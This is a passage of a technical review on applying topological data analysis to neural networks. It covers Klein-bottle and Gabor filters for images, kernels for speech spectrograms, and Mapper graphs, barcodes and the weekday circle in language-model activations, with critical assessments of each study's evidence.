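g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ² ) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

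Here x′ = x cos ω + y sin ω is the position along direction ω, and y′ = −x sin ω + y cos ω is the position across it. The wavelength is λ, the phase ψ moves the stripes sideways, and σ and γ set how the wave fades.

Love and colleagues show that the Klein filters are nearly a special case of Gabor filters. Without the fading, suitable Gabor filters are sin(πt/2) for edges and −cos(πt) for lines, where t is the position along the chosen direction. The corresponding Klein formulas are t and 2t² − 1. Each pair of formulas gives the same values at t = −1, 0 and 1, so the two methods produce the same 3×3 filters for vertical and horizontal patterns sampled at pixel centres.

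Gabor filters have five parameters, and the team argues that topology is useful because it identifies, from photographs, a two-parameter family that engineers might otherwise have to find by trial and error. To test this, the team compared Klein filters with one other set of Gabor filters, which they chose for high contrast and call "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". The Klein filters did as well or better on three collections of digit images and two of cat and dog images, both after 100 training images and after a full epoch.

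The rival set was a weak one. Its directions and phases both take the values 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so every filter is diagonal, with no vertical or horizontal edges or lines. The sixteen combinations also contain duplicates. Turning ω by 180 degrees changes the sign of x′ and y′. The fading factor stays the same because it contains only squares, and the cosine becomes

cos(−2πx′/λ + ψ) = cos(2πx′/λ − ψ)

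Reversing the phase as well therefore restores the original filter:

g(ω + π, −ψ) = g(ω, ψ)

The sixteen combinations give only eight different filters.

This identity is the same gluing that turned the two angles of the patch formula into a Klein bottle, so Gabor filters with a fixed wavelength and width, taken over all directions and phases, also form a Klein bottle. The comparison was between two samples from surfaces of the same topology, so any difference between them must come from the wavelength, the fading or the choice of directions.

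A set of eight diagonal filters sometimes performed as well as the Klein filters, which suggests that most of the benefit comes simply from having oriented edge and line detectors. The shuffling test adds some evidence that knowing which filters are similar also helps. None of these experiments isolates a benefit from the circle or the Klein bottle as a closed shape.

### A prior instead of fixed filters, 2026

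Fixed filters can't adapt when the data require different ones. A prior is less rigid. It is a probability distribution that makes some filters more likely at the start, and training can override it with enough evidence. Beketov and Snopov propose priors of this kind in *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors*, posted in April 2026 and published in August. They cite earlier work in which Gabor priors made three well-known types of image network train faster. Gabor priors don't use topology, so that result also favours the edge-detector explanation.

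Beketov and Snopov plan to train a variational autoencoder on useful filters and then use it as the source of the prior. The autoencoder's encoder turns each input into a position in a small latent space plus a range of uncertainty, and its decoder rebuilds the input from a random point in that range. The latent space is normally flat, but they want it to be a Klein bottle so that the model can only produce filters that vary in the way the theory predicts.

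The difficulty is drawing random points on a Klein bottle in a way that lets the network learn from its errors. The method draws each point on a flat plane and wraps the plane around the surface. The wrapping first subtracts whole multiples of 2 from x and of 1 from y, leaving x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. If x is still 1 or more, it then replaces (x, y) with (x − 1, 1 − y), reversing y to create the twist. For example, (3.3, 0.2) first becomes (1.3, 0.2) and then (0.3, 0.8). The map jumps only along the seams, which have no area, so training can use ordinary gradients everywhere else.

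To check the target, they drew 500 filters from the Klein formula and computed their barcodes. One loop and the cavity disappeared when they switched from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 3, as expected for a Klein bottle. The 3×3 grid is therefore fine enough to preserve the surface.

Learning a distribution of these filters with simple autoencoders was "not so easy", so for their demonstration Beketov and Snopov instead generated 100,000 images of a small circle drawn on a square whose sides join like those of a Klein bottle. Their model reconstructed these images better than a model with a torus as its latent space, but worse than one with a flat plane. On a topological score that compares the barcodes of the images and their reconstructions, their model started ahead of both others, and the flat model did not overtake it.

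This shows that a model with a built-in Klein bottle can learn data made to fit one. Even on that data, the unrestricted model gave better reconstructions. Beketov and Snopov did not train any image classifier with the proposed prior, so its value for image networks is untested.

### What is known about the shape of speech

A speech version of the study of photograph patches would start with patches of spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing how strong each frequency is at each moment.

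For *Topological data analysis of human vowels*, Bonafos and colleagues recorded 20 French speakers saying eight vowels in seven ways, such as loudly or on a rising scale, ten times each. They computed separate barcodes for each of the 11,200 recordings, whereas the photograph study computed one for thousands of patches together. Their barcodes therefore describe single sounds, not the range of patterns in speech.

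They turned each recording into three different objects. One is a point cloud made of delayed copies of the sound wave. If x₁, x₂, … are successive samples of the wave, each point has the form

(xᵢ, xᵢ₊τ, xᵢ₊₂τ, …)

for a fixed delay τ. A steady vowel repeats itself many times a second, so these points travel round and round a loop. The second object is the spectrogram as a landscape, with loudness as height, and the third is the set of points where the spectrogram is zero. The same recording gave very different barcodes in the three cases.

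Adding the barcodes to standard acoustic features improved a classifier's predictions of the vowel and the speaker, and the zeros of the spectrogram were the most helpful for predicting gender. The gender result needs some caution because the error estimate leaves out individual recordings rather than whole speakers. With 560 recordings from each person, a classifier can predict gender well by recognising the speaker.

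Neither this study nor Yu's later work on speech filters computes the barcode of a cloud of spectrogram patches, so neither provides a counterpart to the Klein bottle of photographs. The shape for speech would probably be different. In a photograph, rotating an edge gives another edge that could easily occur. In a spectrogram, an edge across time is the start or end of a sound, and an edge across frequency is the boundary of a frequency band, such as a resonance of the mouth. Slanted edges occur when a resonance glides up or down, but some slopes may be too rare to complete a circle. The slopes also depend on the spectrogram's settings. Halving the milliseconds per pixel stretches the picture along the time axis and changes the angle of every slanted edge, although the sound is the same.

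### Kernels that respond to change over time

Because of this difference between the axes, rotating a spectrogram destroys its meaning. In *Topological Deep Learning for Speech Data*, Yu therefore drops the circle of rotated edges and looks for filters, or kernels, that respond strongly to change over time.

Write a 3×3 kernel as three columns [v₁, v₂, v₃], one for each of three successive moments. Each column holds three weights for neighbouring frequencies. Yu defines the kernel's contrast as

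√( |v₁ − v₂|² + |v₂ − v₃|² )

which is zero when all three columns are equal. Two conditions then define the space of kernels. The squares of the nine weights add up to 1, and the columns add up to zero:

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

The second condition consists of three equations, one for each frequency, and reduces nine dimensions to six. Fixing the length leaves a 5-dimensional sphere. The second condition removes only the part of the kernel that has no contrast, although Yu calls it contrast-maximising. Contrast still ranges from 1 to √3 on the sphere.

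To organise this sphere, Yu uses SO(3), the group of rotations of three-dimensional space. A rotation Q acts on all three columns at once and gives [Qv₁, Qv₂, Qv₃]. The lengths and angles of the columns stay the same, and so does the contrast. Kernels that differ only by a rotation belong to one type, and two numbers, x = |v₁|² and y = |v₃|², identify the type. The possible values satisfy

9(x + y − 2/3)² + 3(x − y)² ≤ 1

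which is an ellipse with its interior, so the types form a disc.

Yu selects two types of kernel from opposite points on the edge of this disc. Before scaling, all three rows of one kernel are (1, 0, −1), and all three rows of the other are (1, −2, 1). The "orthogonal feature layer" uses these kernels and their negatives as filters, each randomly rotated.

Every column of the two starting kernels is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so a rotation replaces (1, 1, 1) with another vector u of the same length. Each filter combines a random frequency profile u with a fixed time profile, for example [u, 0, −u]. Since u can point in any direction, the filters of one type form an ordinary sphere. Yu's general theorem gives a projective plane for this type, but that would require u and −u to produce the same filter, and they produce opposite ones. The method therefore assumes that all frequency profiles are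 equally useful for speech, which Yu does not check against recordings.

### Phoneme recognition

Yu tested the filters on phoneme recognition. Software cut recordings from SpeechBox, an archive of spoken English, into phonemes. Yu then merged very similar vowels and took 500 examples of each remaining class. The networks had two convolutional layers with 64 filters each. The circle and Klein filters both clearly outperformed an ordinary first layer, and the orthogonal features did slightly better than either.

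Yu then replaced the time profile (1, −2, 1) with (1, 0, 1) and got the best result, an accuracy of nearly 70%. The ranking was the same on two other collections, TIMIT and half of LJSpeech. Accuracies were highest on LJSpeech and lowest on TIMIT.

The best-performing kernels do not satisfy the condition that defined the space. The three time profiles below are each scaled so that the complete kernel has unit length.

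| Time profile | Columns add up to zero | Contrast | Response to a steady sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | yes | 1 | none |
| 1, −2, 1 | yes | √3 ≈ 1.73 | none |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | 1 | depends on its frequencies |

The last column suggests why the change helped. In a steady vowel, the spectrogram has the same column p at all three moments, so the kernel's response is

p · (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

which is zero whenever the columns add up to zero. A layer that obeys Yu's condition passes on nothing about the steady part of a vowel, although the frequencies present in that part are what distinguish one vowel from another. The profile (1, 0, 1) restores this information. Two thirds of its squared length lies in the constant component that the condition was meant to exclude. It also has less contrast than the profile it replaced. The improvement therefore counts against the principle behind the design,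 at least for phonemes.

Yu's other experiments also make it doubtful that the particular shape matters. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the speech kernels again beat an ordinary network and did about as well as Klein filters. If the kernels had succeeded on speech because they suit the two unequal axes of a spectrogram, they should have done worse on photographs, where edges occur in all directions. Yu also tried several other ways of generating kernels from the rotations and found almost identical accuracy on speech. All these layers use fixed filters, but unlike the 2018 trials on digits, the study has no layer of fixed random filters to show how much fixing the filters contributes by itself.

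The success of circle and Klein filters on speech contradicts an earlier claim that they were unsuitable for audio. Yu suspects that the earlier code omitted audio normalisation. If so, this one preprocessing step reversed the ranking of Klein and ordinary filters, so small differences between filter sets deserve little confidence until someone reproduces them with different preprocessing. Yu's training curves also do not show the variation between repeated runs, which makes it hard to judge which of the smaller differences would hold with a different random seed.

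### The reversal under noise

Yu also added white noise to the training recordings but not to the validation recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, the results matched those without noise. At 0 decibels, where the two are equally strong, the Klein filters were best, the orthogonal features came second among the fixed designs, and the circle filters were worst.

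Yu suggests that heavy noise destroys the vertical stripes that the orthogonal features detect. Differences in how much the filters average may also explain the results. White noise varies irregularly between neighbouring cells of a spectrogram, while speech mostly changes more slowly. Adding neighbouring cells therefore preserves the speech and cancels much of the noise, whereas subtracting them does the opposite. All circle filters subtract. If Yu built the Klein filters from the published definition, some of them average, because the weights of their vertical and horizontal lines all have the same sign. The orthogonal features fall in between, since the profile (1, 0, 1) adds across time but a random u often subtracts across frequencies. This matches the order Yu observed. Subtracting the mean from every Klein filter and repeating the test would show whether their advantage comes from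 averaging.

The validation recordings were clean, so the experiment measures how well a network learns from noisy examples. It doesn't test how well the network recognises noisy speech, and the filters might rank differently on that task.

### The missing measurement

Yu did not examine the filters that ordinary speech networks learn, so there is no evidence that training on speech leads to anything like the orthogonal features.

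One could test whether speech networks learn first-layer filters that resemble the best kernels. The filters [u, 0, −u] form one sphere and the filters [u, 0, u] another, and each filter in one is at distance √2 from every filter in the other. Up to that scale, a dense sample should give two long H0 bars, no long H1 bar and two long H2 bars. A primary circle would instead give one component and one loop. Training 100 small speech networks and pooling their first-layer filters, as Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did with digits, would provide 6,400 filters to compare with both patterns. The analysis would have to skip the usual subtraction of each filter's mean, which removes part of the constant component that made the best kernels work.

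## From images and speech to language models, 2025–2026

In 2025 Carlsson's group published *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong about applying their methods to language models. The post responds to suggestions from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It shows the VGG16 graphs from 2018, which Mapper produced directly from the image network's filters. For language models, the group writes that working with "raw" weights or activations yields "limited insights", so they first extract features with a sparse autoencoder and build the Mapper graph from those.

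The post doesn't describe any failed experiments on raw weights or activations, so readers have to take this judgement on trust. The judgement still deserves to be taken seriously because it comes from the people who first applied the method to image filters.

### Sparse autoencoders and a graph of GPT-2's features

A language model's activation vector for one word seems to mix many things at once, such as the word's meaning, its grammatical role and the topic of the text. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind *AudioSAE*, tries to separate them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the standard form. An encoder matrix E turns the activation x into a list f of feature strengths, and a decoder matrix D turns the list back into an approximation of x:

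f = ReLU(E·x), x̂ = D·f

Training chooses both matrices to minimise, over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty because training needs gradients. The list f is longer than x, but only a few entries are nonzero for any one word. Each column of D is the direction of one feature in activation space. If x̂ = 3a + 2b for two columns a and b, the autoencoder represents the activation as feature a at strength 3 plus feature b at strength 2. Researchers usually label a feature by the words that activate it most.

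Carlsson's group used features that OpenAI had extracted from GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, and compared them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They built the graph with Cobalt, a Mapper-like product from BluelightAI. They have a commercial interest in BluelightAI, much as Carlsson did with Ayasdi's software in 2018.

One region of the graph is a path of three groups. Phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with" are at one end, verbs such as "connect" and "belong" are in the middle, and phrases such as "according to" and "listening to" are at the other end.

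The group interprets the path as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit and detailed ones. Grammar explains the path at least as well, since all eight phrases the post lists for its two ends finish with "to" or "with", and all five verbs in the middle can take "to". "Listening to" fits this pattern but is hardly a more explicit relationship than "belong". To test the grammatical explanation, one could check where the graph places features for "cause", "own" and "contain", which express relationships without either preposition.

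In a later comment, the group shared a notebook for making such graphs. It compares the features' decoder vectors, whereas the post's graph compared how strongly features activate together across a collection of texts, and the group says the resulting graphs look a little different. The notebook's graph gathers many "previous token" features, which depend on the word before the current one. The group found that most of the automatic descriptions of these features were wrong. This finding is more useful than the three-group path because it corrects descriptions that other researchers might rely on. The group suggests that a single attention head might compute or use these features, but had not checked.

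The post includes no barcode, no graph of randomly chosen directions for comparison, and no experiment that changes a feature. It also does not compare the graph with a plain list of each feature's nearest neighbours, which might have revealed the previous-token features just as well. By the standards applied to the image networks, the GPT-2 graph is a visualisation for generating hypotheses. These examples do not justify the post's summary, which calls the method "quite powerful".

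### Why shapes in filters may not reappear in language models

A 3×3 filter and a 3×3 image patch are both nine numbers on the same grid, so an analyst can recognise a vertical edge in a filter and compare the cloud of filters with a cloud of patches from photographs. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* relies on this when it argues that filters should take on the shape of common patches. The 768 numbers in a GPT-2-small activation have no such layout. Most of the model's weights act on vectors the model has learned, so there is no separate collection of natural examples to compare the weights with. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of topology in language models, reported no known application of the Klein bottle approach to language processing.

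The circle of edges also relies on rotational symmetry, which text lacks. A slightly rotated edge is still a plausible edge, and Love and colleagues build this into their layers. Spectrograms break this symmetry, and rotating a sentence has no meaning. The nearest equivalent in text is replacing one word with another, but these changes are discrete, and repeating them rarely leads back to the original sentence. This argument concerns the shape that filters should form. Image filters can still help with other data, as Klein filters also beat an ordinary first layer on speech.

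A separate problem is that high dimensions can hide a real loop. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in spaces of up to 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. They scored each barcode by the gap between its longest and second-longest H1 bars, as a share of the longest. In 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a σ of about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, ordinary distances no longer revealed the loop beyond about 30 dimensions.

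The cause is easy to calculate. If two points are a distance D apart before the noise, their expected squared distance afterwards is

D² + 2dσ²

where d is the number of dimensions. The noise adds the same amount to every pair, and the amount grows with d. Taking the square root gives these typical distances on the circle for σ = 0.25.

| Dimensions | Very close neighbours (D ≈ 0) | Opposite points (D = 2) | Ratio |
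|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 8 (image filters after subtracting the mean) | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.3 |
| 768 (GPT-2-small activations) | 9.80 | 10.00 | 1.02 |

A barcode can detect the circle only if neighbouring points join at a much shorter distance than opposite points do. In 768 dimensions, the two distances differ by just 2%. The last row probably exaggerates the problem for real models, whose activations do not vary equally in all directions. It still shows that a barcode without a long loop is weak evidence that a language model's activations contain no circle.

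Damrich and colleagues' remedy was to use distances based on random walks. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure how long a random walk along the links takes to get from one point to another and back. A few stray links across the circle hardly change this time, but they can greatly shorten the shortest path. In 50 dimensions, random-walk distances matched or beat ordinary ones on nearly all the artificial shapes. They also did best on six sets of gene activity measurements with known cycles. Shortest-path distances, which Naitzat and colleagues used on image networks, improved results only modestly on the noisy circle.

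The same experiments weaken an argument for TopoAct, the Mapper viewer described earlier. Rathore and colleagues warned that t-SNE and UMAP distort loops, but on the noisy circle both projections preserved the loop much better than a barcode computed from the original distances. Damrich and colleagues recommend their method for neural network activations but did not test it on them. They also reported each method at its best settings, which they could identify because they knew the right answer, and an analyst of a language model would not know it.

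The choice of distance, density cut and lens also matters for images, where changing k alone changed the result from one loop to five. But an analyst can check a surprising shape in image filters by looking at them. The equivalent check is weaker for language models, because the points have no visible form and readers can find a theme in almost any list of words. The GPT-2 path also came from the densest part of the feature space, and the group leaves open whether the sparser parts have interesting structure.

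### Vision transformers

GPT-2 differs from VGG16 in both its data and its architecture, so either difference could explain a missing circle. Vision transformers help separate the two because they process photographs with the architecture of a language model. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the best-known design, which cuts an image into patches of 16×16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The first layer multiplies this list by a learned matrix, whose rows are effectively filters as large as the patch.

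The leading principal components of these filters look like plausible building blocks for the fine detail within a patch. The network also learns a position vector for each patch, and patches close together in the image tend to have similar vectors. The transformer therefore learns from data the spatial layout that convolutional networks have built in, which suggests that some of the structure in image networks comes from the photographs they are trained on.

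This does not show that the filters form the primary circle, because filters at only a few angles could have the same principal components as filters at every angle. A direct test would fit an edge or a line to each 16×16 filter and check whether the angles cover the full circle. If they do, the data would be a better explanation for the circle than convolution.

Topological studies of vision transformers have looked at activations. Świder's (2024) master's thesis, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, compared a vision transformer with VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each point was one image's activation at one layer, with up to 500 images per class. In the transformer, the typical number of loops rose over the first four blocks, stayed near 500 until the eighth and fell to about 300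 in the eleventh. In the two ResNets, the number rose most in the final stage.

Świder concludes that the transformer behaves differently from convolutional networks, but architecture was not the only difference between them. The transformer had been pre-trained on other images and received enlarged inputs. Its points came from a single summary vector, the class token, while the points for the other networks came from a layer's whole output. Training a transformer and a ResNet from scratch on the same images, and averaging each layer's output into one vector per image, would make the comparison fairer. The number of points should also be the same for each network, because Świder found that barcodes from 100 and 500 images differed more than barcodes from training and test images.

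Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-IV*, trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and measured how its barcodes changed during training. They followed one validation image, which gives 197 points in 384 dimensions at each layer. They compared neighbouring layers using the bottleneck distance, which is the largest mismatch left after pairing the bars of two barcodes as well as possible. This distance fell over 100 epochs, although peaks remained around layers 3, 10 and 12.

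Kapil and Upla say that 197 points are too sparse to recover the true shape, so they treat the barcodes only as signatures whose trends may be informative. Those trends still need to be repeated on more images and given the same check for scale as the layer distances of Purvine and colleagues.

Neither study examines filters, so it remains unclear whether the primary circle survives a change of architecture when the data stay the same.

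### Attention maps and word vectors

The case for transfer is stronger for attention maps, where researchers applied the method to text before applying it to the speech model HuBERT. On text, they have used topological features of these maps to detect machine-written passages and to judge whether sentences are grammatical. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) applied the method to computer code, again counting components and loops as the threshold on attention weights changes.

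A classifier can use such features on a new kind of data as long as they differ between the two classes, even if they don't mean the same thing in text, speech and code. Tempo and silence may account for some of the HuBERT results, and text length could play a similar role. Every row of an attention map adds up to one, so longer texts have smaller weights on average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, every weight is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, all six links pass and the graph has 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops. If the same head spreads its attention evenly over six tokens, every weight is about 0.17, so no links pass and there are no loops. A fair comparison therefore needs texts of equal length.

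Newer studies apply persistent homology to much larger language models, but the points in their point clouds represent very different things. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) computes components and loops from the models' token activations. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ill-posed questions, does the same for the tokens of a single question, after reducing the number of dimensions. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) takes the attention maps from the last 15 layers, flattens each map into a vector and treats each head as a point.

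| Study | One point | One cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | a 3×3 spatial filter | filters of one layer, often from many networks |
| Rathore and colleagues, BERT | the activations of one token | all tokens in a collection of texts |
| *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* | a sparse autoencoder feature | the features of GPT-2-small |
| *TIPS* | one token at one layer | the tokens of one question |
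| *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* | the whole attention map of one head | the heads of 15 layers for one response |

A loop in one row of this table is not evidence of a loop in another. Length is again a problem for clouds that come from a single text. A question of 12 tokens gives exactly 11 finite H0 bars, however the model represents it, and too few points for many loops. If ill-posed questions tend to be shorter or longer than others, a classifier could succeed by counting bars. For the cloud of heads, a response of 100 tokens gives vectors with 10,000 coordinates, and the noise problem that Damrich and colleagues describe may be severe in that many dimensions.

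Some studies go further and change the network. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) summarises two of them. Gardinazzi and colleagues tracked topological features from layer to layer to choose which layers of a language model to remove. Balderas and colleagues used persistent homology to rank the neurons of BERT, and compressed the model substantially while maintaining its performance. These results go beyond visualisation because they predict which parts a model can do without. To show that topology deserves the credit, one would also have to remove the same number of layers or neurons by a simple rule, such as dropping the layers that change their input least, and find that performance falls further.

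*The Shape of Reasoning* and *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) apply topology to the reasoning that a model writes out. This may help to judge the quality of an answer, but the written steps are the model's output, so their shape does not show how its layers are organised.

Rathore and colleagues applied Mapper to the raw activations of BERT, an approach that Carlsson's group later considered of limited use. They ran 4,780 English sentences through the model and built graphs from the activations of 81,857 tokens at each of its 12 layers. Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in language processing, helped interpret the graphs' branches.

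In layer 12, a chain of nodes containing both "me" and "my" splits into a branch for each word. In layer 9, one structure separates mentions of water in the sea, in recipes and in the weather, and another separates "in" as a word for time from "in" as a word for place. Layer 3 has a split between adjectives of size, such as "bigger", and adjectives of quality, such as "better".

The branches for "in" are better evidence than those for "me" and "my". BERT starts with a fixed vector for each word, so even an untrained copy might separate "me" from "my", but it should not separate two uses of the same word by meaning. Rathore and colleagues point out one sentence in which "me bike" appears among the uses of "my". This suggests that the branch reflects meaning, but a single sentence is weak support. Running an untrained BERT and counting how many uses of "in" fall on the correct branch would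 settle both questions.

Srikumar also works on a project that classifies prepositions by meaning, including time and place, so he was well placed to recognise the distinction but also more likely to notice it than other patterns. The graphs use different settings, with 80 or 100 intervals, 30% or 40% overlap, and Euclidean or cosine distance. As with the image networks, it would help to know how many settings produce each branch.

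Despite these doubts, the BERT graphs suggest that "limited insights" is too pessimistic for raw activations. A plausible reason the graphs show word groups, even though loops are so hard to find in high dimensions, is that Mapper's clusters depend mostly on near neighbours. Damrich and colleagues note that a point's nearest neighbours remain informative when distances in general have become similar. Finding a loop with a barcode, however, depends on comparing near neighbours with points on the far side of the loop.

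### The weekday circle

The best-known shape in language models is a circle of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues found without a barcode or a Mapper graph. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, the months in another and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

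To search more systematically, Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by whether each group's cloud of points could be split into simpler parts. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers do not know whether the other high-scoring groups contain structures they failed to recognise.

A barcode would probably confirm the loop, but it could also mislead. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce an H1 bar from 0.87 to 1.95, and points covering the whole circle produce one from 0 to about 1.73. Both bars are long, so an analyst who looked only at H1 might mistake seven separate clusters for a continuous ring. The H0 bars distinguish the two cases, because the seven points stay separate until 0.87, while the points covering the whole circle join almost at once.

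Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B a set of 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral completed 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but completed only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

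For the intervention, they fitted a map from the activation of the day's name to a point on a circle:

day α → ( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

They moved this point to the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. Two numbers therefore carry nearly all the information about the day that the model uses. None of the branches or loops in the Mapper studies has passed a test of this kind.

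*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B solves calendar problems using ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle as one might expect. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues located the calculation in layer 18 by swapping parts of the activations between questions. Transplanting the sum from a plain problem such as "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers normal questions about months. Transplanting the result of a question about months into a plain addition made the model write the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. These neurons also handle weekdays and hours. The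 circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

This is compatible with the earlier intervention. Engels and colleagues changed the day at the start of the calculation, so any later mechanism would have received the new day, whether it rotates a circle or adds whole numbers. Their experiment shows that the circle stores the day. Their stronger claim, that the circle is the basic unit of the computation, does not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, although the models they tested might work differently. The addition neurons also use circular patterns, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. A loop in the layer 18 barcode would not show which of these circles produced it.

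### Seven points or a ring

On the primary circle, a point halfway between two edges is an edge at an angle in between. Engels and colleagues looked for similar intermediate points between weekdays. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation at layer 2 around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Each step had a much smaller effect near a weekday than between weekdays. Across the whole plane, the model was least sensitive along seven spokes, one for each day. An earlier study had found smooth changes when steering around the circle, but it had intervened close to the output.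 Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes when they intervened there, but they found a staircase pattern when they intervened early.

They also looked for anything that might lie between the days on the circle. Clock times moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute. An equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

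Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, then appeared on the other day's spoke once that day became the more likely of the two.

These tests are unusually thorough, since they include unrelated phrases, random directions of equal size and three models. However, part of the staircase comes from the output scores of the weekday names, which are separate words, though a weaker staircase remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those scores. They also acknowledge that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

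Gupta and colleagues' experiment with ordinary web text supports the position of Carlsson's group on raw activations. Across thousands of excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of their activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. The surrounding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, much as stronger light shifts all nine pixels of an image patch. Lee and colleagues could remove the effect of lighting by subtracting one number because they knew what each pixel represented, but removing the equivalent shift from text activations required a specially built set of sentences.

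### Method, shape and interpretation

Researchers now apply Mapper and persistent homology to tokens, attention heads and autoencoder features. The methods have clearly transferred in this sense, but that shows little by itself, because they can be applied to any point cloud. Attention features also help classify text, speech and code, which is better evidence, but it shows only that the features carry useful information in each case.

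There is much less evidence that a particular shape transfers. Edges and weekdays both form loops, and there may be a common reason. The statistics of photographs change little when every edge turns slightly, and the statistics of text may change little when every weekday shifts by one day. Gupta and colleagues cite research that traces such circles to regularities in the training data. But the points, the spaces and the methods of discovery all differ, and none of the language-model studies described here reports a Klein bottle.

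The interpretation has not transferred to language models. Carlsson's group writes that a circle may indicate periodic behaviour, which is true of weekdays, but a circle alone does not show that the gaps along it mean anything or that the model calculates by moving around it. Researchers learned both by changing activations and observing the output.

Continuity is hard to test with weekdays because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues suggest that colour would be a better test. Hues also form a circle, and orange is halfway between red and yellow. If a language model's hues form a ring, moving its activation steadily from red to yellow should make it name orange on the way, and sensitivity should stay roughly even throughout.
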